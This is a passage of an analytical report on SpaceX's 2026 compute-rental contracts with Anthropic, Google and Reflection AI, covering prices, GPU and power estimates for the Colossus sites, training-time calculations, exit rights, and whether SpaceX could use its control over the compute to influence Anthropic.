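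Constantin concludes that SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 because it could not make the site work for Grok, and denies that the company had surplus capacity. That denial is hard to accept, because The New York Times found that xAI had left more than half of Colossus unused, and SpaceX told investors that the agreements with Anthropic let it earn money from "unused compute capacity". The technical trouble probably explains why SpaceX chose to rent out this site.

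### Anthropic's contracts from May to October 2026

Musk wrote in February that Anthropic "hates Western Civilization". In the week before the deal, he spent time with its senior staff and said they had impressed him. On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1. Neither company gave a price. Brown later announced that the deal had grown to include capacity at Colossus II, according to Verdict's *anthropic secures spacex deal*.

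SpaceX disclosed the price on 20 May, when it published the prospectus for its share offering. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while SpaceX brought the capacity into service. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) puts the total at nearly $45 billion over three years. The final prospectus, dated 12 June, put the capacity at about 325,000 GPUs across the two sites.

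The two companies signed and amended several more agreements through October. At the end of September, Reuters saw an Anthropic filing in which the maximum had risen to $84.5 billion, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). When Anthropic published its own prospectus on 26 October, the maximum was $120.5 billion. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms each company disclosed.

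| Date in 2026 | Capacity | Payment | Right to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | All of Colossus 1: over 300 megawatts and over 220,000 GPUs | Not published | Not published |
| 20 May | Capacity at Colossus 1 and Colossus II | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 | 90 days' notice |
| 12 June | About 325,000 GPUs at the two sites | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 | 90 days' notice after the first three months |
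| 30 September | Nvidia GPUs in SpaceX's data centres | Up to $84.5 billion | 90 days' notice |
| 26 October | Nvidia GPUs, with full delivery expected in December | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month after full delivery | 90 days' notice after January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for another |

Anthropic has firmly committed to much less than these totals. Under the June terms, neither side could give notice for three months, and the contract then had to run for another 90 days, so it would last a minimum of about six months. Musk called it a 180-day lease and wrote that SpaceX, rather than Anthropic, had asked for the short term. SpaceX wanted the option to use the capacity for its own models if needed.

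The October terms lengthened the period before either company can end the agreements. The earliest they can now end is between April and June 2027, depending on the agreement and the exact date in January or March when notice becomes possible. Anthropic would pay $120.5 billion only if it kept all the capacity for the full term. It repeated these figures in an amended prospectus on 10 November.

The monthly payment at full delivery is about 2.5 times the June rate. Reports of the October terms don't give an updated number of GPUs, so it is unclear how much of the increase pays for additional chips and how much for newer or more expensive ones.

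### What Anthropic and SpaceX gained

Anthropic raised its usage limits on the day it announced the deal. It doubled how much most paying customers could use Claude Code, its programming tool, in any five-hour period. It also stopped lowering that limit at busy times for subscribers to its Pro and Max plans, and let outside developers send many more requests to its Opus models.

These increases took effect before Anthropic had access to the whole site, and the company also credited its other recent compute deals. But most of the capacity from those deals was due later. Amazon was to provide nearly a gigawatt by the end of 2026, and capacity from Google and Broadcom would start to arrive in 2027. Without Colossus 1, Anthropic might have had to delay the increases, or reverse them if demand kept growing.

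SpaceX's gain from the agreements appears in its accounts. Its AI business lost $2.5 billion on revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*. In the second quarter the loss fell to $1.26 billion, as The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* reports, and revenue rose to $2.56 billion. Cloud agreements brought in $1.6 billion of that, according to SiliconANGLE.

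AI revenue then rose to $7.6 billion in the third quarter, a little over half of SpaceX's total of $14.58 billion. *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (Sriram, 2026) attributes most of it to renting out computing capacity. TechRadar puts rentals alone at more than half of SpaceX's revenue, which is probably too high for the third quarter because the AI business also includes Grok and the social network X. If those earned about as much as in the second quarter, rentals came to roughly 45% of the total. The share may have passed half since then as Anthropic and Google received more chips.

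Anthropic probably supplied about a third of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. SpaceX attributed 34.5% of its revenue that quarter to an unnamed "Customer B", up from 19.5% in the second quarter. Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* reports that Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, identified the customer as Anthropic. The share amounts to about $5 billion, or $1.68 billion a month. Cape Fear Advisors points out that the monthly figure lies between Anthropic's June and October rates, as one would expect while SpaceX was still delivering the capacity.

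It is less certain how profitable the rentals will be. SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, told investors in September that new equipment was paying for itself in less than a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Stock Chases 3-Week Winning Streak*. But the AI business spent $16.4 billion on equipment and buildings in the third quarter, more than twice its revenue, and SpaceX expects spending to stay near that level. Both figures can be right, because equipment earns most of its rent after the quarter in which SpaceX buys it. Johnsen's estimate depends on rental prices staying high, however, and the largest customers can leave at 90 days' notice once their initial periods end.

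When rents are high, SpaceX also gives up more money by using its chips for Grok. In August, Musk renamed a group chat of several hundred AI engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to The New York Times. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* reports that he also asked engineers to justify their use of GPUs and prioritized revenue per GPU over scores on AI tests. In November SpaceX disbanded the 60-person team behind Grok's image and video generator.

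### Google, Reflection AI and other customers

Google signed its agreement on 5 June. It pays $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and related equipment, after a period of lower fees during delivery. The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026) puts the total at about US$30 billion; the $38.7 billion in its title is in Singapore dollars. Google pays more than twice as much per chip as Anthropic did under the June terms, probably because Google's chips are newer.

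Google owns far more computing capacity than Anthropic. It attributed the deal to rising demand for its Gemini Enterprise agent platform, according to Daily Pakistan's *Google, Anthropic commit Billions to SpaceX as Musk expands AI Empire*. Google also reportedly owns around 6% of SpaceX.

If SpaceX had not provided the chips by 30 September, or within a one-month grace period after that, Google could cancel the contract or accept fewer chips for a proportionately lower fee. After 31 December 2026, either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. The New York Times put Google's payments at only about $800 million a month. Delivery of fewer chips would explain the lower figure, but neither company has confirmed that this happened.

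Reflection AI, an American company that develops models with openly available weights, is a much smaller customer. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company agreed to pay $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029, or up to $6.3 billion. Its contract covers GB300s, which are newer Blackwell chips.

The contracts that Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI had signed by the end of June would be worth more than $80 billion if they ran their full terms. SpaceX reported only $14.1 billion of contracted sales from the cloud agreements it signed that quarter, according to SiliconANGLE. The smaller figure probably excludes payments that customers could avoid by cancelling.

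In September, Johnsen announced another rental agreement, worth $1.11 billion a month from 1 December, without naming the customer. The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026) describes the customer as a fourth one, but it may have been Anthropic. SpaceX's cloud contracts typically run for three years, which would make this one worth about $40 billion. Adding this to the roughly $45 billion that Anthropic had agreed to pay by June gives $85 billion, close to the maximum of $84.5 billion that Reuters found at the end of September. The match could be a coincidence, but if the customer is Anthropic, adding the new payments to Anthropic's $3.1 billion a month would count the same money twice.

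SpaceX has told the US securities regulator that it has a merger agreement with Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, according to Cape Fear Advisors. After a merger, any work that Cursor did on Colossus would be SpaceX's own use of its chips rather than a rental.

### Possible expansion

At The New York Times' DealBook Summit on 18 November, the newspaper's columnist Andrew Ross Sorkin asked Musk about speculation that Anthropic would end its contracts with SpaceX. Musk thought this unlikely and said the "highest probability outcome" was that Anthropic would want another 10 gigawatts. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Names 2 Anthropic Favorites Ahead Of Its IPO* reports that he also described a worst case, in which strict limits on AI would leave Anthropic unable to use the capacity.

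This was Musk's account of a private conversation, and there is no contract for the 10 gigawatts. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* notes that Musk gave no delivery dates and did not say Anthropic had agreed to pay for the capacity. Musk also had an interest in reassuring SpaceX's shareholders that its largest customer would stay.

SpaceX could not yet supply that much. On 30 September it had 1.7 gigawatts of nameplate capacity, the rated power draw of all its installed chips. It expected to have between 2.5 and 3 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and Musk said in October that he would be surprised by less than 13 gigawatts at the end of 2027. Even if SpaceX reached 13 gigawatts, an order from Anthropic for 10 more gigawatts would take almost all the capacity added during 2027. In November SpaceX announced plans to spend more than $74 billion on two new computing campuses.

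In May, Anthropic also expressed interest in developing several gigawatts of computing capacity in orbit with SpaceX, but it has not committed to this either. At the end of November, Musk wrote that Google also wanted to rent more capacity, but he gave no amount and announced no new agreement.

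## How large the rented fleets are

Colossus 1 has about 230,000 chips, roughly twice as many as the 110,000 or so in the first cluster that SpaceX started up at Colossus II. But Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the newer cluster at 278,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the 276,000 at Colossus 1, and the newer cluster needs 30% less power. People also describe a fleet by its contract value or by the time it would take to complete a training run, and these measures can be just as misleading as chip counts.

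### Chips and H100-equivalents

Companies often publish chip counts, which are easy to understand but don't show the type of chip. H100-equivalents adjust for differences in chip speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls the measure an imperfect proxy because it uses the maximum rate in each chip's specification, and real performance can differ. For example, an H200 counts the same as an H100, although its extra memory helps it serve more users at once.

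The measure also does not account for the network connecting the chips. A developer that rented 276,000 H100s in small lots from a hundred suppliers would match Colossus 1 in H100-equivalents, but it couldn't use them for a conventional training run.

Developers rarely publish chip counts for their whole fleets, so analysts estimate them from other figures. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* converts this capacity into chips using the power each type needs, assuming that OpenAI's additions each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales. The resulting estimate is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic in the same month is 1.19 million, with an interval from 842,000 to 1.72 million. Estimates of whole fleets are therefore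 much rougher than those for Colossus 1, for which Musk published the number of each type of chip.

### What a megawatt covers

Owners usually give the size of a data centre in megawatts, but they don't all count the same equipment. SpaceX's prospectus gives 210 megawatts for the 110,000 GB200s in the first cluster at Colossus II, or 1.9 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI believes that figure covers only the servers that contain the chips. It estimates that the cluster's IT power, the capacity all the computing hardware needs, is 239 megawatts, or 2.2 kilowatts per chip.

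To estimate a facility's total power, including cooling and other overheads, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) multiplies IT power by about 1.2 for the hyperscalers and 1.4 for other companies, unless better evidence about a site is available. The 1.4 multiplier would bring the first cluster to about 335 megawatts, or three kilowatts per chip. "One gigawatt" of GB200s could therefore mean about 520,000 chips if the figure covers only servers, 460,000 if it covers all IT power, and 330,000 if it also includes cooling and other overheads.

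SpaceX reports nameplate capacity, which counts installed chips whether or not they are running. According to New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure*, this capacity rose from 400 megawatts in mid-2025 to 1.4 gigawatts a year later. It had reached 1.7 gigawatts by 30 September 2026.

Nameplate capacity can be more than a site can run. In September 2025, satellite images showed that some of the chillers at Colossus 1 were gone, while large cooling towers were still under construction. Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the site's IT power from 340 to 268 megawatts until November. The chips presumably stayed in place, so nameplate capacity would not have changed.

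According to Epoch AI's *Data centers*, data centres draw an average of 60–80% of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance. A site that draws 70% may therefore be working normally.

Some of the largest figures are for power supplies for chips that have yet to arrive. Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Musk gave a "tentative target" of 20 gigawatts of power and cooling by the end of 2027, and said SpaceX would probably get close to 15 even with delays. SpaceX intends to build more power and cooling than its GPUs can use. On the same call, Musk expected the computing capacity itself to be closer to 10 gigawatts than 5.

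Even an accurate figure for IT power doesn't show how much computing a site gets from its electricity. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Huawei's chips therefore provide about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, about 40% of the nearly 1,200 at Colossus II.

### The one-gigawatt claim at Colossus II

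In January 2026 Musk claimed that Colossus II had reached one gigawatt. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, Epoch AI estimated from satellite images that the site had only about 350 megawatts of cooling. Epoch AI concluded that the site could not run the advertised 550,000 Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter, and expected it to reach one gigawatt in May.

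Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat, so a site can't run more hardware than it can cool. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that its analysts measure chillers and cooling towers in satellite and aerial images and infer how much power this cooling equipment could support. They then compare the result with permits and company statements.

An estimate made with this method closely matched figures later published in SpaceX's prospectus. In August 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers at Colossus II and estimated in *xAI's Colossus 2* that they could remove about 200 megawatts of heat, enough for roughly 110,000 GB200s. Nine months later, the prospectus listed 110,000 GB200s and 210 megawatts for the first cluster there.

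The prospectus also showed that a site's cooling capacity gives only an upper limit on its IT power. Epoch AI now puts the site's IT power in January at 239 megawatts, about a third less than the cooling estimate, because SpaceX had installed cooling equipment before the chips. Musk's claim was about four times that figure, and about three times the site's total power including cooling and other overheads.

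SpaceX reached the claimed capacity within months. Epoch AI estimates that IT power at Colossus II rose from 490 megawatts in early April to 946 megawatts in mid-June. Including overheads, the site would have passed one gigawatt between those dates, in line with Epoch AI's forecast.

SpaceX's more recent figures agree fairly well with the satellite evidence. Epoch AI's estimates for the two Colossus sites total about 1.3 gigawatts in June, compared with the 1.4 gigawatts SpaceX reported for the end of that month. Epoch AI's latest figure for Colossus II is 1,246 megawatts, which brings the total to about 1.6 gigawatts, compared with the 1.7 gigawatts SpaceX reported for September. Differences of this size are unsurprising, because SpaceX reportedly also uses smaller data centres elsewhere, and about one in five of Epoch AI's estimates of IT power may be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4.

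IBTimes UK reports that SpaceX expected to have nearly 2.2 gigawatts of capacity by the end of October, but by 24 November the company had not confirmed that it had reached that figure. If it did, Epoch AI's estimates do not yet include about a quarter of its capacity.

### From chips to training runs

To find out what a cluster could train, one multiplies the number of chips by their speed, by the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and by the time available. Suppose that Colossus 1 had 220,000 H100s, that each could perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and that the training run used 35% of this peak speed:

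220,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations a day

At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, would take about 15 days. Training Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, would take two and a half months.

The answer depends heavily on precision, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. Shorter numbers are less exact, but a chip can process more of them per second. The H100's peak is 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute*, and roughly half that with 16-bit numbers. The example's 10¹⁵ is therefore the speed with 16-bit numbers. Major AI laboratories now widely train with 8-bit numbers, which could halve the time if the chips achieved the same share of their peak.

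The mixture of chips affects the length of the run less. Epoch AI estimates the peak speed of Colossus 1 at 5.46 × 10²⁰ operations per second with 8-bit numbers, and the 16-bit figure would be about half that. Because the site has faster Blackwell chips as well as H100s and H200s, it should finish the run in 12 days instead of 15. But if the Blackwell chips have to wait for the others, the run would take 14 to 15 days.

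| Assumptions about Colossus 1 | Precision | Share of peak speed | Operations per day | Days to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220,000 H100s | 16-bit | 35% | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 15 |
| 220,000 H100s | 8-bit | 35% | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 8 |
| Actual mixture of chips, all fully used | 16-bit | 35% | 8.3 × 10²⁴ | 12 |
| Actual mixture of chips, all fully used | 8-bit | 35% | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 6 |
| Actual mixture, at the pace of the H100s | 16-bit | 35% | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 15 |
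| 220,000 H100s | 16-bit | 11% | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 48 |

The last row assumes 11% utilisation, the level SpaceX reportedly achieved across its fleet. The run would then take about seven weeks, so how well the engineers run the cluster can matter more than which chips it contains.

These times all assume that one training run uses the whole site. xAI came fairly close to this in February 2025, when it reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs there. Developers also need chips for other research. Epoch AI estimates that most of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. The number of operations a fleet performs in a year is therefore a poor guide to the size of the largest model trained on it.

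### What an hour on a chip costs

Under the June terms, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs, or about $5.30 per GPU-hour in a month of about 730 hours. Google pays $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs, or about $11.50 per GPU-hour.

Google pays more than twice as much per chip as Anthropic, but its chips are faster. robonomics assumes that Anthropic's 325,000 GPUs are the 230,000 at Colossus 1 plus 95,000 from Colossus II, and that all of Google's are Blackwell chips at Colossus II. By Epoch AI's speed figures, Anthropic would then have about 516,000 H100-equivalents and Google about 278,000. Anthropic would pay $3.30 an hour for each H100-equivalent and Google $4.50, or about 37% more.

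Several other differences could explain the remaining gap. Google's contract came a month later, while prices were rising. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. Anthropic may have got a discount for taking a whole site with older, mixed hardware that SpaceX had trouble using. Both contracts also cover ordinary processors and other equipment, possibly in different amounts. Or the two companies may pay the same price for Blackwell chips. In that case, Anthropic's 95,000 would account for about $795 million of its monthly payment, and it would pay only about $2.70 per GPU-hour for Colossus 1.

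Google's price is high even for Blackwell chips. robonomics found public on-demand prices of $10.50 per GPU-hour at CoreWeave and $9.08 at Spheron, a smaller provider. A customer that signs for several years would normally expect to pay less.

Anthropic probably also pays SpaceX a higher hourly rate per H100-equivalent than it pays its other suppliers. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If its fleet had stayed at the size Epoch AI estimated for December, Anthropic would have spent an average of about $1.70 an hour for each H100-equivalent. With the smallest fleet in Epoch AI's range, the average would be about $2.45, still well below $3.30. The true average was probably lower, since Anthropic was adding capacity during those months. Epoch AI also suggests that Anthropic may be paying a large premium for Colossus.

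At these prices, SpaceX recovers its costs quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the first 110,000-chip cluster at Colossus II had a capital cost of $9.1 billion. If the chips Google rents cost about the same, Google's payments would cover that amount in ten months, before running costs. SpaceX's chief financial officer has similarly claimed that new equipment pays for itself in less than a year. The capacity that Anthropic rented in June would take about 17 months to pay for itself on the same basis.

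The total value of a contract is a poor guide to the size of the fleet. Anthropic must pay Amazon at least $110 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity, and will pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion. These totals are similar, but the Amazon agreement runs for ten years, so its minimum averages about $0.9 billion a month, while SpaceX will receive about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery.

Contract value is especially hard to interpret when the number of chips is unknown, as it is for SpaceX's October terms. Those terms add about $1.85 billion a month to what Anthropic agreed to pay in June, which would pay for about 220,000 more GPUs at Google's price or about 480,000 at Anthropic's average price in June. The lower number seems more likely because Epoch AI's latest estimate implies that Colossus II has about 580,000 chips, and fewer than 400,000 would be left after subtracting Google's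 chips and the 95,000 already in Anthropic's contract.

### Rented clusters beside the rest of the world's compute

Epoch AI now ranks Colossus II as the largest AI data centre in the world by both computing capacity and power. On 6 November it still ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana higher on power, but it has since raised its estimate for Colossus II from 946 to 1,246 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

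The table shows Epoch AI's five largest sites by computing capacity, with Colossus 1 for comparison.

| Site | Run by | Main users | H100-equivalents | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus II | SpaceX | SpaceX, Anthropic and others | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 | 1,240 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 | 790 |
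| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 770,000 | 676 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 | 1,210 |
| Colossus 1 | SpaceX | Anthropic | 276,000 | 340 | 810 |

Prometheus is the only one of the five largest sites that its owner keeps entirely for itself. OpenAI or Anthropic uses all or part of each of the other four without owning it.

Anthropic also rents New Carlisle, part of Amazon's Project Rainier, which has three times the computing capacity of Colossus 1. Colossus 1 held the record for capacity in early 2025 with 200,000 H100-equivalents, but the record has doubled about every seven months since the site opened. The record for power has doubled more slowly, about every ten months according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, because newer chips do more computing with each megawatt. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus II until the second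 half of 2027. It forecasts that two data centres, QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa and Meta's Hyperion, will each reach about 3.5 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2027.

The largest data centre isn't necessarily the largest training cluster. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they share a hardware owner or operator and are close together, usually within ten kilometres, even if no network joins them. A site may also have several tenants. If robonomics is right about where the chips are, Google and Anthropic together rented about 205,000 GPUs at Colossus II in June, so SpaceX could have used only the rest to train Grok. robonomics puts the rented share at around 40%, based on a total of 550,000 GPUs, but Epoch AI counted only about 440,000 there at the time, which would make it nearly half.

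Any single site has a small share of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were operating if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. Colossus 1 had about 1.7% of the 16 million.

No estimate of the world total for late 2026 is as detailed, but Epoch AI expected computing capacity to double or triple during the year. At that rate, the operating total would have reached 30 to 44 million by the end of November. Colossus II would then have 3% to 5% of the world's AI compute, and Colossus 1 less than 1%. Epoch AI has located only part of this capacity. In September it estimated that the 86 sites in its data contained 44% of the world's AI compute.

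The rented clusters are much larger relative to their tenants' fleets. The capacity Anthropic rented from SpaceX in June equals about 43% of Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's whole fleet six months earlier. That estimate excludes the chips that Amazon and other cloud companies use to run Claude for their own customers, which might add about 25% to it. Anthropic was also adding capacity quickly from other suppliers, and some forecasters expected it to have five or six gigawatts by the end of 2026. Colossus 1 would then provide only about 6% of Anthropic's power capacity.

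### Whether Colossus 1 is "inference capacity"

In May, Anthropic presented Colossus 1 as capacity for its subscribers. Five months later, Anthropic's prospectus described the company's compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides this compute between training, research and customers.

According to Tom's Hardware's analysis of the prospectus, at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers, down from at most 44% a year earlier. Up to another 7% went to free use of Claude, and at least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

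These figures are compatible with Anthropic using Colossus 1 only to serve customers. If chips were divided in the same way as costs, 27% of the fleet that Epoch AI estimates for December would be about 320,000 H100-equivalents, more than all of Colossus 1. The accounts also cover only the first few weeks of the SpaceX agreement. They show how Anthropic divided its spending across all its suppliers, but not which work it ran in Memphis.

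Accounting categories also differ from technical ones. When Anthropic's engineers use Claude to write code, the chips perform inference, but the cost counts as research and development. Training involves inference too, since developers often have a model produce many answers and then train it on the best ones. The share of Anthropic's computing that is technically inference is therefore higher than 27%, possibly much higher.

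A developer can also increase its training capacity by renting a cluster only for inference. Suppose Anthropic serves some subscribers from New Carlisle, Indiana, and then moves that work to Colossus 1. It could use the freed chips in New Carlisle for training. Everything Anthropic said about Colossus 1 would still be true, even though renting it had made a larger training run possible.

Use of a cluster can also change by the hour. Before the SpaceX deal, Anthropic lowered some customers' usage limits at busy times, so demand evidently varied over the day. A developer that rents enough chips for the busiest hours has spare chips at night, which it can use for experiments.

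For these reasons, "inference capacity" describes how a tenant is currently using a cluster, not a lasting property of the cluster. On the assumptions in the first example above, Anthropic could stop serving customers from Colossus 1 for 15 days, complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations and then resume service. An annual report would correctly show that the site had spent 96% of the year on inference.

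## Who can withdraw or redirect rented capacity

Anthropic decides whether Colossus 1 does training or inference, but only while SpaceX supplies the site. Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that its business could suffer if suppliers "curtailed, repriced, or terminated" its compute, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Control over capacity here means the power to end the supply, change its price or reassign the machines to another user.

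Whether a company can withdraw rented capacity depends on its contract as well as on whether it owns or operates the chips. AI XPV Platform owns TPU racks that Anthropic leases, but it cannot take them back while Anthropic keeps to the lease. An operator can disconnect a rack within minutes, but unless its contract allows this, it would be in breach and might have to pay damages. SpaceX can physically withdraw capacity at Colossus and has a contractual right to do so, although it cannot use that right immediately.

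### Anthropic's supply contracts

In a filing on 10 November, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The table lists the main suppliers. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) gives the SpaceX terms from the same filing. Google's minimum comes from the amendment of 2 November, as reported by Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). Information on most of the exit rights comes from Tom's Hardware's analysis of the October prospectus.

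| Supplier | Chips | Sum | Term | Right to end the contract early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | Google TPUs | About $161.2 billion before interest | Five-year leases, the first from 2026 | Neither side, except after a default |
| Google | TPUs | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic, if Google fails to correct a serious breach |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either side, on 90 days' notice after January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for another |
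| Amazon | Trainium and others | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic, if Amazon fails to correct a serious breach |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Anthropic, if Microsoft fails to correct a serious breach, or for capacity it does not deliver |
| Nscale | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Anthropic, after an uncorrected serious breach or missed targets for delivery or availability |
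| Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Either side, for $34.9 billion of it, if Lambda does not lease a building in time; otherwise Anthropic, after an uncorrected serious breach or missed delivery dates |
| AMD | MI450 GPUs | Expected to exceed $20 billion, with no fixed minimum | From 2027 | Anthropic, if AMD fails to correct a serious breach |

Excluding AMD, these contracts total about $644 billion. The rest of the $900.9 billion presumably pays mainly for buildings, power and smaller supply deals. The total does not include another $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity that Anthropic expects to take between 2028 and 2031.

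Infobae reports that $213.8 billion of the total is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing, buildings and regulatory approval. SpaceX's maximum and the conditional part of the Lambda contract would account for about $155 billion of that, if Anthropic counts both in full.

### Why most of the contracts bind the tenant

Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay, so it owes a minimum sum whether or not it uses the capacity. If Anthropic spent only $100 billion of the $121.3 billion it committed to spend with Google by July 2033, it would still have to pay the remaining $21.3 billion. Anthropic could switch to a cheaper supplier, but it would then pay two companies for the same work.

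Suppliers want these terms because they have to buy chips and build data centres long before they collect rent. Their lenders want the same terms. AI XPV Platform could borrow against its TPU racks because Anthropic had already committed to five years of rent.

Anthropic, whose own customers can leave at any time, therefore bears the risk of weak demand, as *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out. Tom's Hardware estimates that five of the largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the capacity, with about $37 billion of that going to SpaceX. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace. If sales disappointed, ending the SpaceX contracts would be the quickest way for Anthropic to cut its costs, and would reduce the annual bill for the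 five contracts to about its current annualized revenue.

Long contracts also give the tenant some protection. A cloud company that stopped supplying Anthropic without good cause would be in breach, and Anthropic could then leave without paying the rest of its minimum commitment. The SpaceX contracts lack this protection after their initial periods, because the same clause then lets either party leave.

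SpaceX could accept such terms because it had built Colossus 1 for its own use and did not need Anthropic's commitment to finance it. It also wanted the option of taking the capacity back. According to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, Musk wrote in June that SpaceX might renew the deal at a lower, equal or higher price, or let it end. A short notice period therefore lets either company press for a new price by threatening to leave, SpaceX when rents are rising and Anthropic when they are falling.

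A supplier can also raise a tenant's costs through financing terms. Anthropic may pay some of its Broadcom rent by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares. UA.News reports that the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, and that Broadcom could then convert the notes at 85% of the market price. Anthropic would keep the machines but pay more for them.

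### The landlord as a private regulator

A company that can take away a developer's compute might be able to influence how the developer behaves. It would then act as a private regulator, setting conditions on the developer's conduct and enforcing them by threatening to cut off the compute.

The argument that an owner can impose conditions on a tenant by threatening to withdraw computing capacity depends on three premises: the tenant cannot quickly replace the capacity, the owner may lawfully end the supply, and the owner has motives beyond the rent. A tenant that could move to another supplier within days would have little reason to obey. An owner with no right to end the supply would risk a lawsuit by doing so, and one that cared only about rent would have no reason to impose conditions.

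When Anthropic announced the Colossus deal in May, Musk wrote that SpaceX would provide compute to companies taking the right steps to make AI good for humanity, but would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if a company's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026) quotes the statement in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, assumes that Musk himself would decide what counts as harm, and calls this a new kind of supply chain risk for Anthropic.

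Musk's approach partly resembles licensing. He met Anthropic's senior staff before agreeing to the lease, to learn how they make Claude safe, and then said SpaceX could withdraw its approval. But a licensing authority normally follows written rules and allows appeals, and Musk's statement did not define harm or give a procedure for deciding whether it had occurred. SpaceX's directors would be a weak check on his judgement, because he is the company's chief executive and chairman and, according to its amended prospectus, the *S-1/A*, his shares let him choose a majority of the board.

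### Whether Anthropic could replace the capacity

Anthropic depends on SpaceX more now than SpaceX's share of its commitments suggests. SpaceX would receive at most $120.5 billion, or 13% of the $900.9 billion total, but much of that total pays for capacity that is years away. Anthropic has $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer, and roughly half would go to SpaceX if its contracts continued.

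SpaceX appears to charge about twice as much per H100-equivalent as Anthropic's other suppliers. If so, SpaceX would provide about a third of the capacity for half of the spending. This estimate is rough because the $70.7 billion also includes buildings and power, but losing a third of its compute would be a serious problem for Anthropic.

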